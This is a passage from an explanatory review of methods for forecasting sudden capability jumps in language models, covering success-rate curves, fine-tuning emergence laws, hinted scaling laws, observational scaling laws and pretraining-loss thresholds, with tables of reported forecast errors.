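The curve fitted to the Pythia models applies only to models trained in a similar way. For single attempts, the formula puts a floor of about 2 on the negative logarithm of the success rate. Taken literally, this means that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above about 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, but it was trained differently, partly on some of the benchmark's practice problems, and its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. A forecaster who extended the curve to later models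 would have missed almost all of that improvement.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts success from the probability a model gives to a correct written solution. Its constants settled much earlier, with models that used up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target, although the final predictions were about as accurate as those based on compute. However, the formula only converts one property of a model into another, so to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers must first predict the probability it will give to those solutions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) develops a related approach that builds proxy metrics from expert solutions.

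### The hindsight objection

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that smoother metrics solve the practical problem of prediction. The company's safety plan assumes that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, so evidence that jumps are artefacts of measurement would support it. The document nevertheless warns against relying on that evidence. People often care about the abrupt metric, such as whether a program works, and it isn't clear that anyone can predict this from the smooth one. Researchers may also find the right smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, too late for it to serve as a warning.

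Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes a similar point with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches one metre. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, because a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Until a person or model has solved a task, it may also be impossible to break it into parts on which performance improves smoothly.

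This objection applies strongly to token edit distance. A program with two wrong characters may be as useless as one with twenty, and a nearly correct sum is of little use. Hu and colleagues reject smooth substitutes for the same reason, since they don't explain the sudden rise in the score that people wanted to understand.

The objection that researchers can choose a smoother metric in hindsight is much weaker against forecasts of success rates, which are the best reply to it. PassUntil measures how often the model fully succeeds, only more finely than an ordinary test does, so there is no substitute metric to choose. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 also concerned programs that passed their checks, and OpenAI registered it in advance. The probability of a correct solution is a substitute, but a researcher can choose it beforehand for any task with a known solution, and the Pythia experiments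 suggest that its relationship to success can be learned from models trained with much less compute.

A smooth measure can also predict an abrupt outcome if the threshold is known. An athlete who can jump 80 centimetres and improves by 2 centimetres a month should clear the one-metre hurdle in about 10 months. Similarly, if a code-writing model becomes useful once it succeeds 90% of the time, a reliable forecast of its success rate also predicts when it will become useful.

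The reply applies only to tasks that somebody has thought to test, that have checkable answers, and that small models occasionally solve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the last condition limits forecasts to tasks with a success rate above zero today. An ability that users discover after a model's release fails the first condition because nobody had tested for it. Accelerated emergence is another exception, because performance can improve faster than forecast even on a task that meets all three conditions.

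Large surprises seem to be rare. Researchers at Google DeepMind searched the literature for tasks on which performance went from about chance to over 90% between one model and the next, and found only a few. They describe two of these jumps, GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Each involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in compute, and the best success-rate forecasts can extend that far. Yet OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Performance on it had been getting worse as models grew, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

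## Fine-tuning small models to reveal a jump early

Success-rate curves are useful only when small models occasionally solve the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues study the harder case where every available model performs at about chance. They ask whether a future model will do better and, if so, at what point in scaling the improvement will begin, a problem they call emergence prediction. Flat test scores can't answer this, so they get more information from the small models by fine-tuning them on the task.

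### How fine-tuning moves the jump

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. Few-shot prompting leaves the model's parameters fixed and includes a few solved examples in the prompt. Snell and colleagues want to forecast few-shot performance, and they use fine-tuning only as a measuring tool.

The researchers used OpenLLaMA V1, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured each checkpoint's scale by its pretraining loss. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, few-shot accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell to a certain level and then rose. After fine-tuning, the curve had the same shape, but accuracy began to rise at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. The shift was about the same for models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. When they fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter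 checkpoints on more data, the jump appeared in even weaker models.

On MMLU, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five didn't move the jump, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short block of extra input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But LoRA, which restricts parameter changes to a very simple form, moved the jump about as far as full fine-tuning did. Changing the parameters therefore seems to matter, although Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or exposes an ability that is already there.

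### The emergence law

The method describes a jump with a flat line that bends upwards:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the jump begins. B is the performance before the jump, and A is the slope after it. As long as L is above E, the model scores B. A second formula, which Snell and colleagues call an emergence law, describes how fine-tuning moves E:

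E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. C is the value of E when D is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The constant k sets the size of the shift, and α sets how quickly it grows with the logarithm of D.

The researchers substitute the second formula into the first and fit all five constants at once to the scores of the fine-tuned models. They can also include the few-shot scores, which show at least that the jump hasn't happened yet. This requires one more constant, because fine-tuning raises the floor B slightly by teaching trivial facts such as which answer is most common. They give more weight to small samples, often of a few hundred examples, because these are closest to the case they want to predict.

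To forecast few-shot performance, the method sets D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to its lower limit, which is assumed to be the number of examples in the prompt. In a hypothetical case with k = 0.001, α = 3 and C = 1.85, the jump begins at a loss of 2.47 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.09 after fine-tuning on 500. With a five-example prompt, the formula predicts a jump at 1.854. Small models that reach a loss of 2.0 would show both jumps after fine-tuning, and the formula would then predict the few-shot jump, which none of them has reached.

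The choice of limit is a convention, because five examples in a prompt are not equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples. The choice makes little difference in practice. In the made-up case, a limit of 1 gives 1.85 and a limit of 50 gives 1.91. Snell and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts barely changed for limits below about ten times the number of examples in the prompt.

### Results on four benchmarks

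The tests covered GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). For each task, the researchers used six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model to fit the law. They located the true jump by fitting the bent line to the few-shot scores of all three model sizes. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of that point (nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

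| Task | Loss at the true jump | Forecast | Error | 90% interval | Longest compute horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 |

All four forecasts met the 0.1-nat standard, but that standard is fairly loose. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, which trained on the same amount of text, differ by 0.1 nats in loss. If OpenLLaMA's loss falls at a similar rate, a forecast could be off by a factor of about 2.6 in compute and still meet the standard. By that rough conversion, the CoLA forecast was off by a factor of almost 2, on a task where the method could predict only 2.3 times ahead.

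The intervals were too narrow. They contained the true jump on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but missed it on MMLU, where it came later than forecast, and on CoLA, where it came earlier. Correct 90% intervals would miss two or more times out of four only about 5% of the time. A second way of calculating the intervals missed on the same two tasks. (The GSM8K forecast lies just outside its own interval because the researchers calculated the two separately.)

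To find out how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoints one by one and repeated the forecast. Each horizon in the table ends at the earliest model past the jump. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs were enough to predict a jump at about 5·10^22. The CommonsenseQA forecast was the most accurate of the four but also the most fragile, since removing just the last checkpoint raised its error from 0.003 to 0.985.

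The GSM8K horizon of 3.9 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on disregarding a failed forecast. Three of the small checkpoints had technically passed the jump, although they scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6%. Without those three, the forecast narrowly failed, with an error of 0.110. With a fourth also removed, it succeeded again, with an error of 0.044. The 3.9 figure comes from this last success. Stopping at the earlier failure would give a horizon of only about 1.3.

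The error also depends on which fine-tuning examples happen to be chosen. The researchers drew two random samples of each size. On CommonsenseQA, using only the first set of samples gave an error of 1.557, and using only the second gave 0.035.

Even if fine-tuning could reliably predict jumps up to four times the compute ahead, that would not span the thirteenfold gap in compute between the two largest GPT-3 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast extended much further, as Snell and colleagues point out, but OpenAI started from models that could already solve some of the problems. The fine-tuning method has the advantage that it can start from models that perform at chance.

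### Comparing training data and forecasting a coding ability

Snell and colleagues tried two practical uses of the method. The first was to compare pretraining datasets without training large models on each. OpenLLaMA V2 differs from V1 mainly in its training text, and V2's few-shot performance on MMLU starts to rise at a higher loss. Since losses on different training sets aren't comparable, they measured both families on C4, a separate collection of web text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they forecast jumps at losses of 2.311 for V2 and 2.254 for V1. The true values were 2.318 and 2.226, so the forecasts had the right order but understated the gap.

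This is a single comparison, and a random guess would be right half the time. A jump at a higher loss doesn't necessarily require less compute, so a developer choosing between datasets would also need to know how quickly each one lowers the loss on C4.

Snell and colleagues also forecast the jump on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all the LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the jump towards weaker models. Using their law, they predicted that the few-shot jump would come about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Their alternative method of calculating uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion.

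Nobody can check this forecast, because no larger LLaMA 2 model exists. It also rests on three models, the minimum needed to locate a bend. The researchers converted loss to parameters using a second curve, whose three constants they fitted to four losses read off a published plot. Meta reportedly did not optimise LLaMA 2's training data for code, so the estimate applies only to larger models trained on the same mixture. A model trained on more code could make the jump at a much smaller size.

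### Costs and assumptions

The method reduces pretraining by reusing checkpoints from one run, but it requires many short fine-tuning runs. For MMLU, the researchers fine-tuned six checkpoints on the full dataset and on two samples of each of six smaller sizes, for a total of 78 runs. The same calculation gives 189 runs for CoLA. Some forecasts stayed accurate with only three well-spaced checkpoints, but on CommonsenseQA one such set gave an error of 1.663 and another gave 0.037, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which to trust.

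Researchers must also name the ability beforehand and collect examples of it. This is easy for school mathematics and harder for abilities like autonomous hacking, which combine many skills. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for such combinations. Even MMLU had no proper training set, so they trained on its test questions and evaluated on its separate validation questions.

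The forecast also assumes that pretraining loss captures everything relevant about a model. This worked well within OpenLLaMA, where models differed only in size and amount of training, but it is less safe when developers change the data or the training method. Zeng, Hui and colleagues compared 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They found that perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, was a misleading guide to performance after fine-tuning. An emergence law fitted to one generation of models may therefore fail on the next if the data or training method changes.

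Random variation between training runs is another problem, since OpenLLaMA offers one run per model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that some small Pythia models never learn a simple repetition task, while others of the same size do. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Zhao (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, likewise concludes that forecasts from scale must account for random variation, even when the metric is continuous. For abilities like these, a forecast should give the probability that a run of a given size will succeed, rather than a single jump point for each model family.

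The largest gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which larger models were already known to improve, and they compared alternative formulas on the same four. They didn't test a task on which performance stays flat, so nobody knows how often the emergence law would predict a jump that doesn't come. The law always gives a loss at which a jump should begin, and it can predict no jump only by giving a loss too low for any model to reach.

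### Software engineering

Software tasks could supply some cases without a jump. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and Velasco, 2024) tested CodeGen models with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters on three such tasks and found no evidence of jumps.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* (2025) applies the emergence law to SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems in software projects. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B raised their success rates from a baseline of 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted curves had root-mean-square errors of 2.22 for LLaMA and 1.02 for Qwen. Performance changed regularly with the amount of fine-tuning data in both models, which come from different families. The results don't show whether the curve predicts the performance of a larger model, which the original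 method was designed to do. The 5% baseline is also well above the near-zero scores that make emergence difficult to predict.

Researchers can measure weak models on such tasks without fine-tuning them. Models fresh from pretraining score almost zero on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, partly because they can't operate the necessary tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) took successful attempts by much stronger models and reran the tests after every code change to find the first edit that made them pass. They then placed each weak model just before that edit.

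They took three measurements at this point: the probability the model gave to the successful edit, how well it picked that edit out from failed alternatives, and how often it succeeded when writing its own edit in up to 16 attempts. Across ten models, these had rank correlations of 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988 with scores after full post-training (the later training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent). HumanEval, the set of short programming problems in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, had a correlation of −0.394 with the same scores. The new measurements therefore contain information that an ordinary coding test misses. But they predict which model will be best after post-training, not when or at what scale a jump will happen.

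### Hints in place of fine-tuning

The longest forecasts from models near zero also leave the parameters unchanged. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) treat fine-tuning as one of several ways to make a test easier by degrees. They give models hints instead. One type of hint shows the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third, logit mixing, combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model. They then fit

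accuracy = max(F, a + (b − a) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size and H is the strength of the hint. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, F is the floor, a and b are the curve's lower and upper limits, and the β terms set its position and steepness. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test, just as the emergence law sets the fine-tuning data to its lower limit.

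The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3·10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs. Without hints, every model below 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, a curve fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOPs predicted the largest model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points. Extrapolating the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. The largest model used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit, a compute horizon of 1,000, and the jump occurred within that range. Across nine choices of which small models to include in the fit, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

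Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The two simpler types of hint need no teacher, but on Delphi, one gave forecasts that were much too high and the other much too low beyond ten times the compute. Averaging the two forecasts cancelled part of the error.

A control experiment helps explain why hints work. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the correct answer outright with probability H. This raised every score, but all the models that had scored zero without help now scored exactly H, so the results didn't show which of them was closer to solving the task. A useful hint has to help stronger models more than weaker ones, even when both start at zero. So does fine-tuning, because a model can raise its accuracy by learning the most common answer, which doesn't help predict a jump.

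The study also supports the concern about random variation. With only one training run at each compute level, the average error for logit mixing rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Even in the 3.3-point result, the 10^23-FLOP target was a single run whose accuracy was known in advance.

Logit mixing also needs a suitable teacher. For Delphi, this was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt, which was possible because the two share a set of tokens. Forecasts were poor when the teacher had to come from the same family as the models under test. Every version of the method also requires a correct solution to each problem, so a forecaster would have no hints or fine-tuning examples for a capability that no person or model has yet demonstrated.

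## Predicting BIG-Bench jumps from weaker models

Fine-tuning and hints both require new experiments on every model in the fit. But existing benchmark scores and training losses already contain a lot of information about weaker models, and researchers have used them to study jumps on BIG-Bench tasks and a few other tests known for abrupt gains. Their results seem to conflict on whether models that perform at chance show any sign of a coming jump. Much of this apparent conflict depends on how many of the models in each fit had already made the jump.

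### Observational scaling laws

Most model families contain only three to five models, too few to trace a sharp rise. Pooling families gives more data points, but the same amount of compute produces much better models in some families than in others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore replaced compute with a measure of what each model can do. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and several tests of commonsense reasoning.

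They compressed these scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. Three sums capture about 97% of it. The largest, which alone captures nearly 80%, is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and the other two mainly reflect reasoning and programming. Together they form a model's capability vector S. Two formulas connect S to compute and to accuracy on a new task:

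S ≈ θ · log C + ν

accuracy ≈ σ(w · S + b)

C is training compute, and σ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. Each task has its own w and b, shared by all families. Within families whose compute is known, a straight-line fit against log C explains more than 90% of the variation in the largest component.

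The published curve for two-digit multiplication illustrates the advantage of predicting from benchmark scores rather than compute. Meta's OPT-66B and Llama-2-7B were trained with similar amounts of compute, about 7.1·10^22 and 8.4·10^22 FLOPs, so a single curve based on compute would have to predict almost the same accuracy for both. Predictions from their benchmark scores, however, are 10% for OPT-66B and 43% for Llama-2-7B. Most of the gap comes from their scores on HumanEval (1% and 13%) and a multilingual test (64% and 75%).

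### Forecasts for four BIG-Bench tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, so many models below this cut-off had near-perfect scores that the prediction was trivial, so they reduced the cut-off to a quarter of that compute. They also dropped GSM8K from the input benchmarks because its word problems involve arithmetic.

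The table gives the root-mean-square error on the held-out models, in points on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The last column, calculated from the published curves, gives the estimated score of a Llama-2 model trained with exactly the cut-off compute.

| Task | Cut-off (FLOPs) | Error using compute | Error using capability scores | Fitted score at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
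| Word unscrambling | 8.4·10^22 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Persian questions | 8.4·10^22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1·10^22 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1·10^22 | 35 | 10 | 18 |

Capability scores reduced the error by 45% to 71%. The largest of the 30 held-out models, Llama-3-70B, used 75 times as much compute as the default cut-off and 300 times as much as the arithmetic cut-off.

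These figures aren't comparable to the compute horizons of earlier methods, however. To predict how well Llama-3-70B unscrambles words, the method uses Llama-3-70B's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained and tested the model. A formula based on compute needs only the planned size of the training run, so the comparison favours capability scores. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers would first have to extrapolate its capability vector from smaller members of its family, and the errors in the table don't include the error from that step. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws, unlike compute-based ones, don't apply directly to pretraining.

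Within that limit, the results held up fairly well. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, then checked them against 20 models released by the start of September, including Llama-3.1-405B, and report accurate predictions on the four tasks. They also moved the cut-off to hold out between 5% and 60% of the models. Across these cut-offs, predictions from capability scores had a lower total error than predictions from compute in seven of eight comparisons. Some of these comparisons split models by task accuracy instead of compute, which is a harder test.

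The method did less well on IPA Transliterate, a BIG-Bench task of converting text to or from phonetic symbols. The extrapolated curve didn't match the actual trend, possibly because none of the input benchmarks measures a similar skill. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that even a smoother metric, the loss on the task's correct answers, has a large kink that is hard to predict.

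Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many rounds. After fitting the curves to weaker models, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection with an error of about 1.5 points, and the score of GPT-4 on the other with an error of about 6 points. Each test had very few held-out models. When they held out 20% of the models on the first collection instead of 10%, the curve underestimated the scores of the strongest models.

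### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Average performance on a task can stay flat while performance on its individual questions changes. Wu and Lo (2024) grouped the questions in six multiple-choice tasks by difficulty and found opposite trends. On hard questions, performance first gets worse as models grow and then improves, in a U shape. On easy questions, it improves, declines for a while and then improves steadily. Before the jump, the two trends roughly cancel, so the average hardly moves. Once performance on easy questions starts to recover, performance on both groups improves and the average rises quickly.

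One of the hard MMLU questions shows how a larger model can do worse. It asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four, and gave 29% to the option that would have been correct without "doesn't". As models get better at physics but still overlook the negation, they become more likely to choose that wrong answer. Performance improves only when they also learn to handle the negation.

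Wu and Lo suggest double descent as an explanation for the results on easy questions. In double descent, a network's errors fall as it grows, rise when it becomes large enough to overfit its training data, and then fall again. This explanation is more doubtful for language models because, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* notes, they usually underfit their data during pretraining.

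Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the scale at which the jump begins. It sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard groups and measures performance with a variant of the Brier score on which higher values are better. It then fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both to larger models, and averages them. Finally, it converts the average into accuracy:

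accuracy = G(½ · [F_easy(x) + F_hard(x)]) + c

Here x is the logarithm of compute. F_easy is a degree-5 polynomial, which can rise, fall and rise again, and F_hard is a degree-2 polynomial, which can be U-shaped. G is a straight line that relates the Brier variant to accuracy in the small models. The constant c makes the average prediction for those models equal their average accuracy.

Wu and Lo show results for their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions. On MMLU, it predicted the rise in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy and compute did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a decent forecast but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo present the comparison mainly in graphs, without an error in points that could be compared with those of Ruan and colleagues. The comparison also doesn't show that Slice-and-Sandwich is better than capability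 scores, because the S-shaped curve used compute alone.

On MMLU, the curve for hard questions fell below the actual results and the curve for easy questions rose above them, so averaging the two made the forecast more accurate. These errors may not cancel on a new task. A degree-5 polynomial has six adjustable constants and can bend sharply just beyond the last data point. Far enough out, it also leaves the range of possible scores, so the method is unsuitable for long extrapolations.

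Another concern is that the method relies on hindsight. Wu and Lo chose the two degrees after observing the U and the inverted U. Berti and colleagues add that the method uses retrospective data to set the difficulty levels and locate the start of the jump, which may limit its predictive power on unseen tasks. A forecaster whose models all perform at chance could use all of them without knowing where the jump begins. But if those models are all well short of the jump, performance on easy questions may still be getting worse, and the fitted curve could extend the decline. Wu and Lo also doubt that every emergent ability shows these two trends. Applying the method to tasks with free-text answers would also require a suitable continuous metric.

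### Tasks that wait for a loss threshold

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares performance with pretraining loss and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. The models had the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese training text, so their losses were comparable. They tested the models on 12 datasets, none of them from BIG-Bench.

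Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The pattern appeared in checkpoints from long training runs of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Another 28 models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four tests.

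To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over all four options, did improve earlier. However, a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 by giving each option a probability of 25%:

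(1 − 0.25)² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75

A model that guesses at random but with confidence scores worse than the 0.75 it would get by giving all four options equal probability. If it gives one random option a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, its expected score is 1.02. The Brier score can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just because the model becomes less confident in its guesses. In the experiment, the score became better than 0.75 only after the loss threshold. A forecaster using this smoother metric could have mistaken the earlier improvement for progress on the exam.

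Du and colleagues write performance, rescaled so that chance is zero, as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. If the amount of training data is fixed, a scaling law for loss turns the threshold into a model size:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.3, a model's loss is 1.0 above L∞, and the threshold is 0.5 above L∞. To reach the threshold, the excess loss has to halve, which takes about ten times as many parameters. The jump is then easy to predict if η is known.

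Researchers can't determine the threshold η from models whose loss is still above it. If every available model has a loss above 2.5 and scores at chance, thresholds of 2.2 and 1.8 fit the data equally well, and so does no threshold at all. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating the performance of models with higher loss cannot predict all of a model's abilities.

Despite the common threshold of 2.2, jumps on different exams don't always come at the same loss, so a jump on one can't be relied on to predict jumps on others. In the OpenLLaMA family, Snell and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU came at a clearly lower loss than the one on GSM8K. Thresholds also can't be transferred between families trained on different text. Like Snell and colleagues, Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on a shared text, and they would also correct for differences in vocabulary. They caution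 that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### How many models had already made the jump

Wu and Lo object that many studies that claim to predict jumps fit their curves partly to models already past the threshold. Such a curve describes a rise that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting the rise from models below the threshold.

The objection applies to observational scaling laws, though less to some tasks than to others. On the fitted curves, a Llama-2 model at the cut-off scores 16 to 18 on the two arithmetic tasks, 9 on word unscrambling and only 2 on Persian questions. The Persian forecast is therefore the closest of the four to a forecast from models at chance, and it was also among the most accurate, with an error of 6 points. However, Ruan and colleagues warn that the 95% confidence intervals can be wider when very few models in the fit are above chance,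 citing Persian questions as the example.

A limit on compute also doesn't exclude capable models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, scored 58% on MMLU with 2.3·10^22 FLOPs. OPT-66B used three times as much compute and scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Both were under the default compute cut-off. Pooling model families therefore works partly because the most efficient families jump with relatively little compute, which shows where the others may jump. This helps a developer whose own models are behind, but it doesn't work for a capability that no model has yet shown.

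Later tests by Ruan and colleagues confirm this dependence. For a harder set of benchmarks, they raised the cut-off to include more models with non-trivial scores and left out benchmarks on which open models had made little progress. They say their method works from models that are "only slightly above random", which is a weaker claim than predicting a jump from models at chance.

Slice-and-Sandwich is meant to work without any models past the jump. It still needs the questions in each difficulty group to show a trend, even if the average doesn't. It also has to fit a line relating the Brier variant to accuracy, using models whose accuracy has hardly changed. If most of them score between 24% and 27% on a four-option test, random variation could strongly affect the line's slope, and any error in the slope grows when the forecast extends to 60%.

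To find a loss threshold directly, researchers need at least one model or checkpoint past it, and preferably several, because scores near chance are noisy. They can then apply the threshold to any new run on the same data, including one that still scores at chance. Fine-tuning can avoid the need for a model past the original threshold by making the jump appear in weaker models.

### Whether the results conflict

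Ruan and colleagues report that emergent abilities are predictable from weaker models, while Du and colleagues conclude that some are not. The two findings are largely compatible because they concern predictions from different evidence. Du and colleagues consider models that have made no progress on the task. Ruan and colleagues include at least a few models that have made some, and they also know how well the target model performs on other benchmarks.

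Capability scores and pretraining loss play similar roles. Weak models get essentially random results on MMLU and GSM8K, so the differences between their capability scores come mostly from other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test commonsense reasoning. Du and colleagues found that performance on both improves steadily as the loss falls. Either measure can therefore track general progress long before a model can do a particular task, but neither shows how much progress the task requires until some model has begun to do it. Capability scores have the advantage of being comparable across model families, which loss values usually aren't.

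The two studies also assume different shapes for the rise. One uses an S-shaped curve, which is never completely flat, and the other uses a formula that gives exactly zero until loss falls to a threshold. The difference is almost impossible to see near chance. The published curve for Persian questions gives Llama-2-7B a score of 1.9 out of 100, and a model with a tenth of the compute a score of 0.2, which an ordinary test couldn't distinguish from zero. Repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, might show which shape is right, but only for tasks with free-text answers.

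Wu and Lo's results are harder to reconcile with the pessimistic conclusion, since both studies use MMLU. If easy and hard questions follow opposite trends, the average can stay flat across weak models while scores on each group change, and those changes may predict a later jump. Du and colleagues based their threshold on averages over all questions, which can't rule this out. But Wu and Lo plotted only a few forecasts and chose the form of their curves after seeing the trends, which is not enough to show that the method is reliable. A convincing test would fix the question groups and polynomials in advance and apply them to models at chance on many new tasks. It would include some tasks on which larger models never improve, to measure the false-alarm rate, which hasn't been done for either Slice-and-Sandwich or observational scaling laws.

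### Later tests

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared observational scaling laws with his own model on held-out tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. In his model, a language model's size influences its underlying capabilities, which determine its benchmark scores apart from some measurement error. His model predicted scores on the held-out tasks more accurately than the scaling laws did.

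Kearns attributes the difference to principal component analysis, which accounts for all the variation in the scores, including random error. The resulting capabilities therefore fit the original benchmarks too closely and carry over less well to new tasks. He also found that the main component was largely a stand-in for model size, which weakens the case for treating the components as distinct abilities. This matters most for a task like IPA Transliterate, where a forecaster needs a measure of one particular skill, not just general progress.

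*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats capabilities as hidden quantities and lets model families differ. It argues that some earlier methods require capabilities to be statistically independent, which real ones may not be, that some aren't intended for future models, and that some lack rigorous statistical guarantees. The restriction to existing models is the most serious of these limitations for anyone who wants advance warning.

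Missing data create a more practical problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies observational scaling laws to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, where 76.7% of the scores are missing, compared with less than 1% in Ruan and colleagues' data. Some benchmarks have results for only two models, and a curve fitted to a single benchmark often has more adjustable constants than there are models with scores. To run the method, the researchers had to fill the gaps with estimates, either in the eight most complete benchmarks or in the whole table. New tests of dangerous or unusual abilities are likely to be closer to the sparser dataset, because few developers will have run them.

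Later work on question difficulty removes one source of hindsight. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that groups tasks by how performance on them changes across a series of small models, without using the large target model's results. Most of the tasks improve steadily across the small models, however, so the method has more information than a forecaster who sees only chance performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which abandons fixed formulas, still describes extrapolating task performance as a challenge, even with carefully constructed metrics.

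## How often benchmark scores can be extrapolated

Most of the forecasts described so far cover only a few tasks, which researchers often chose because performance on them was known to jump. These forecasts can't show how often scores on an ordinary benchmark follow a curve that can be extended to larger models. In a broader check of 46 tasks, performance followed the expected curve on fewer than half.

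### Accurate averages, inaccurate single tasks

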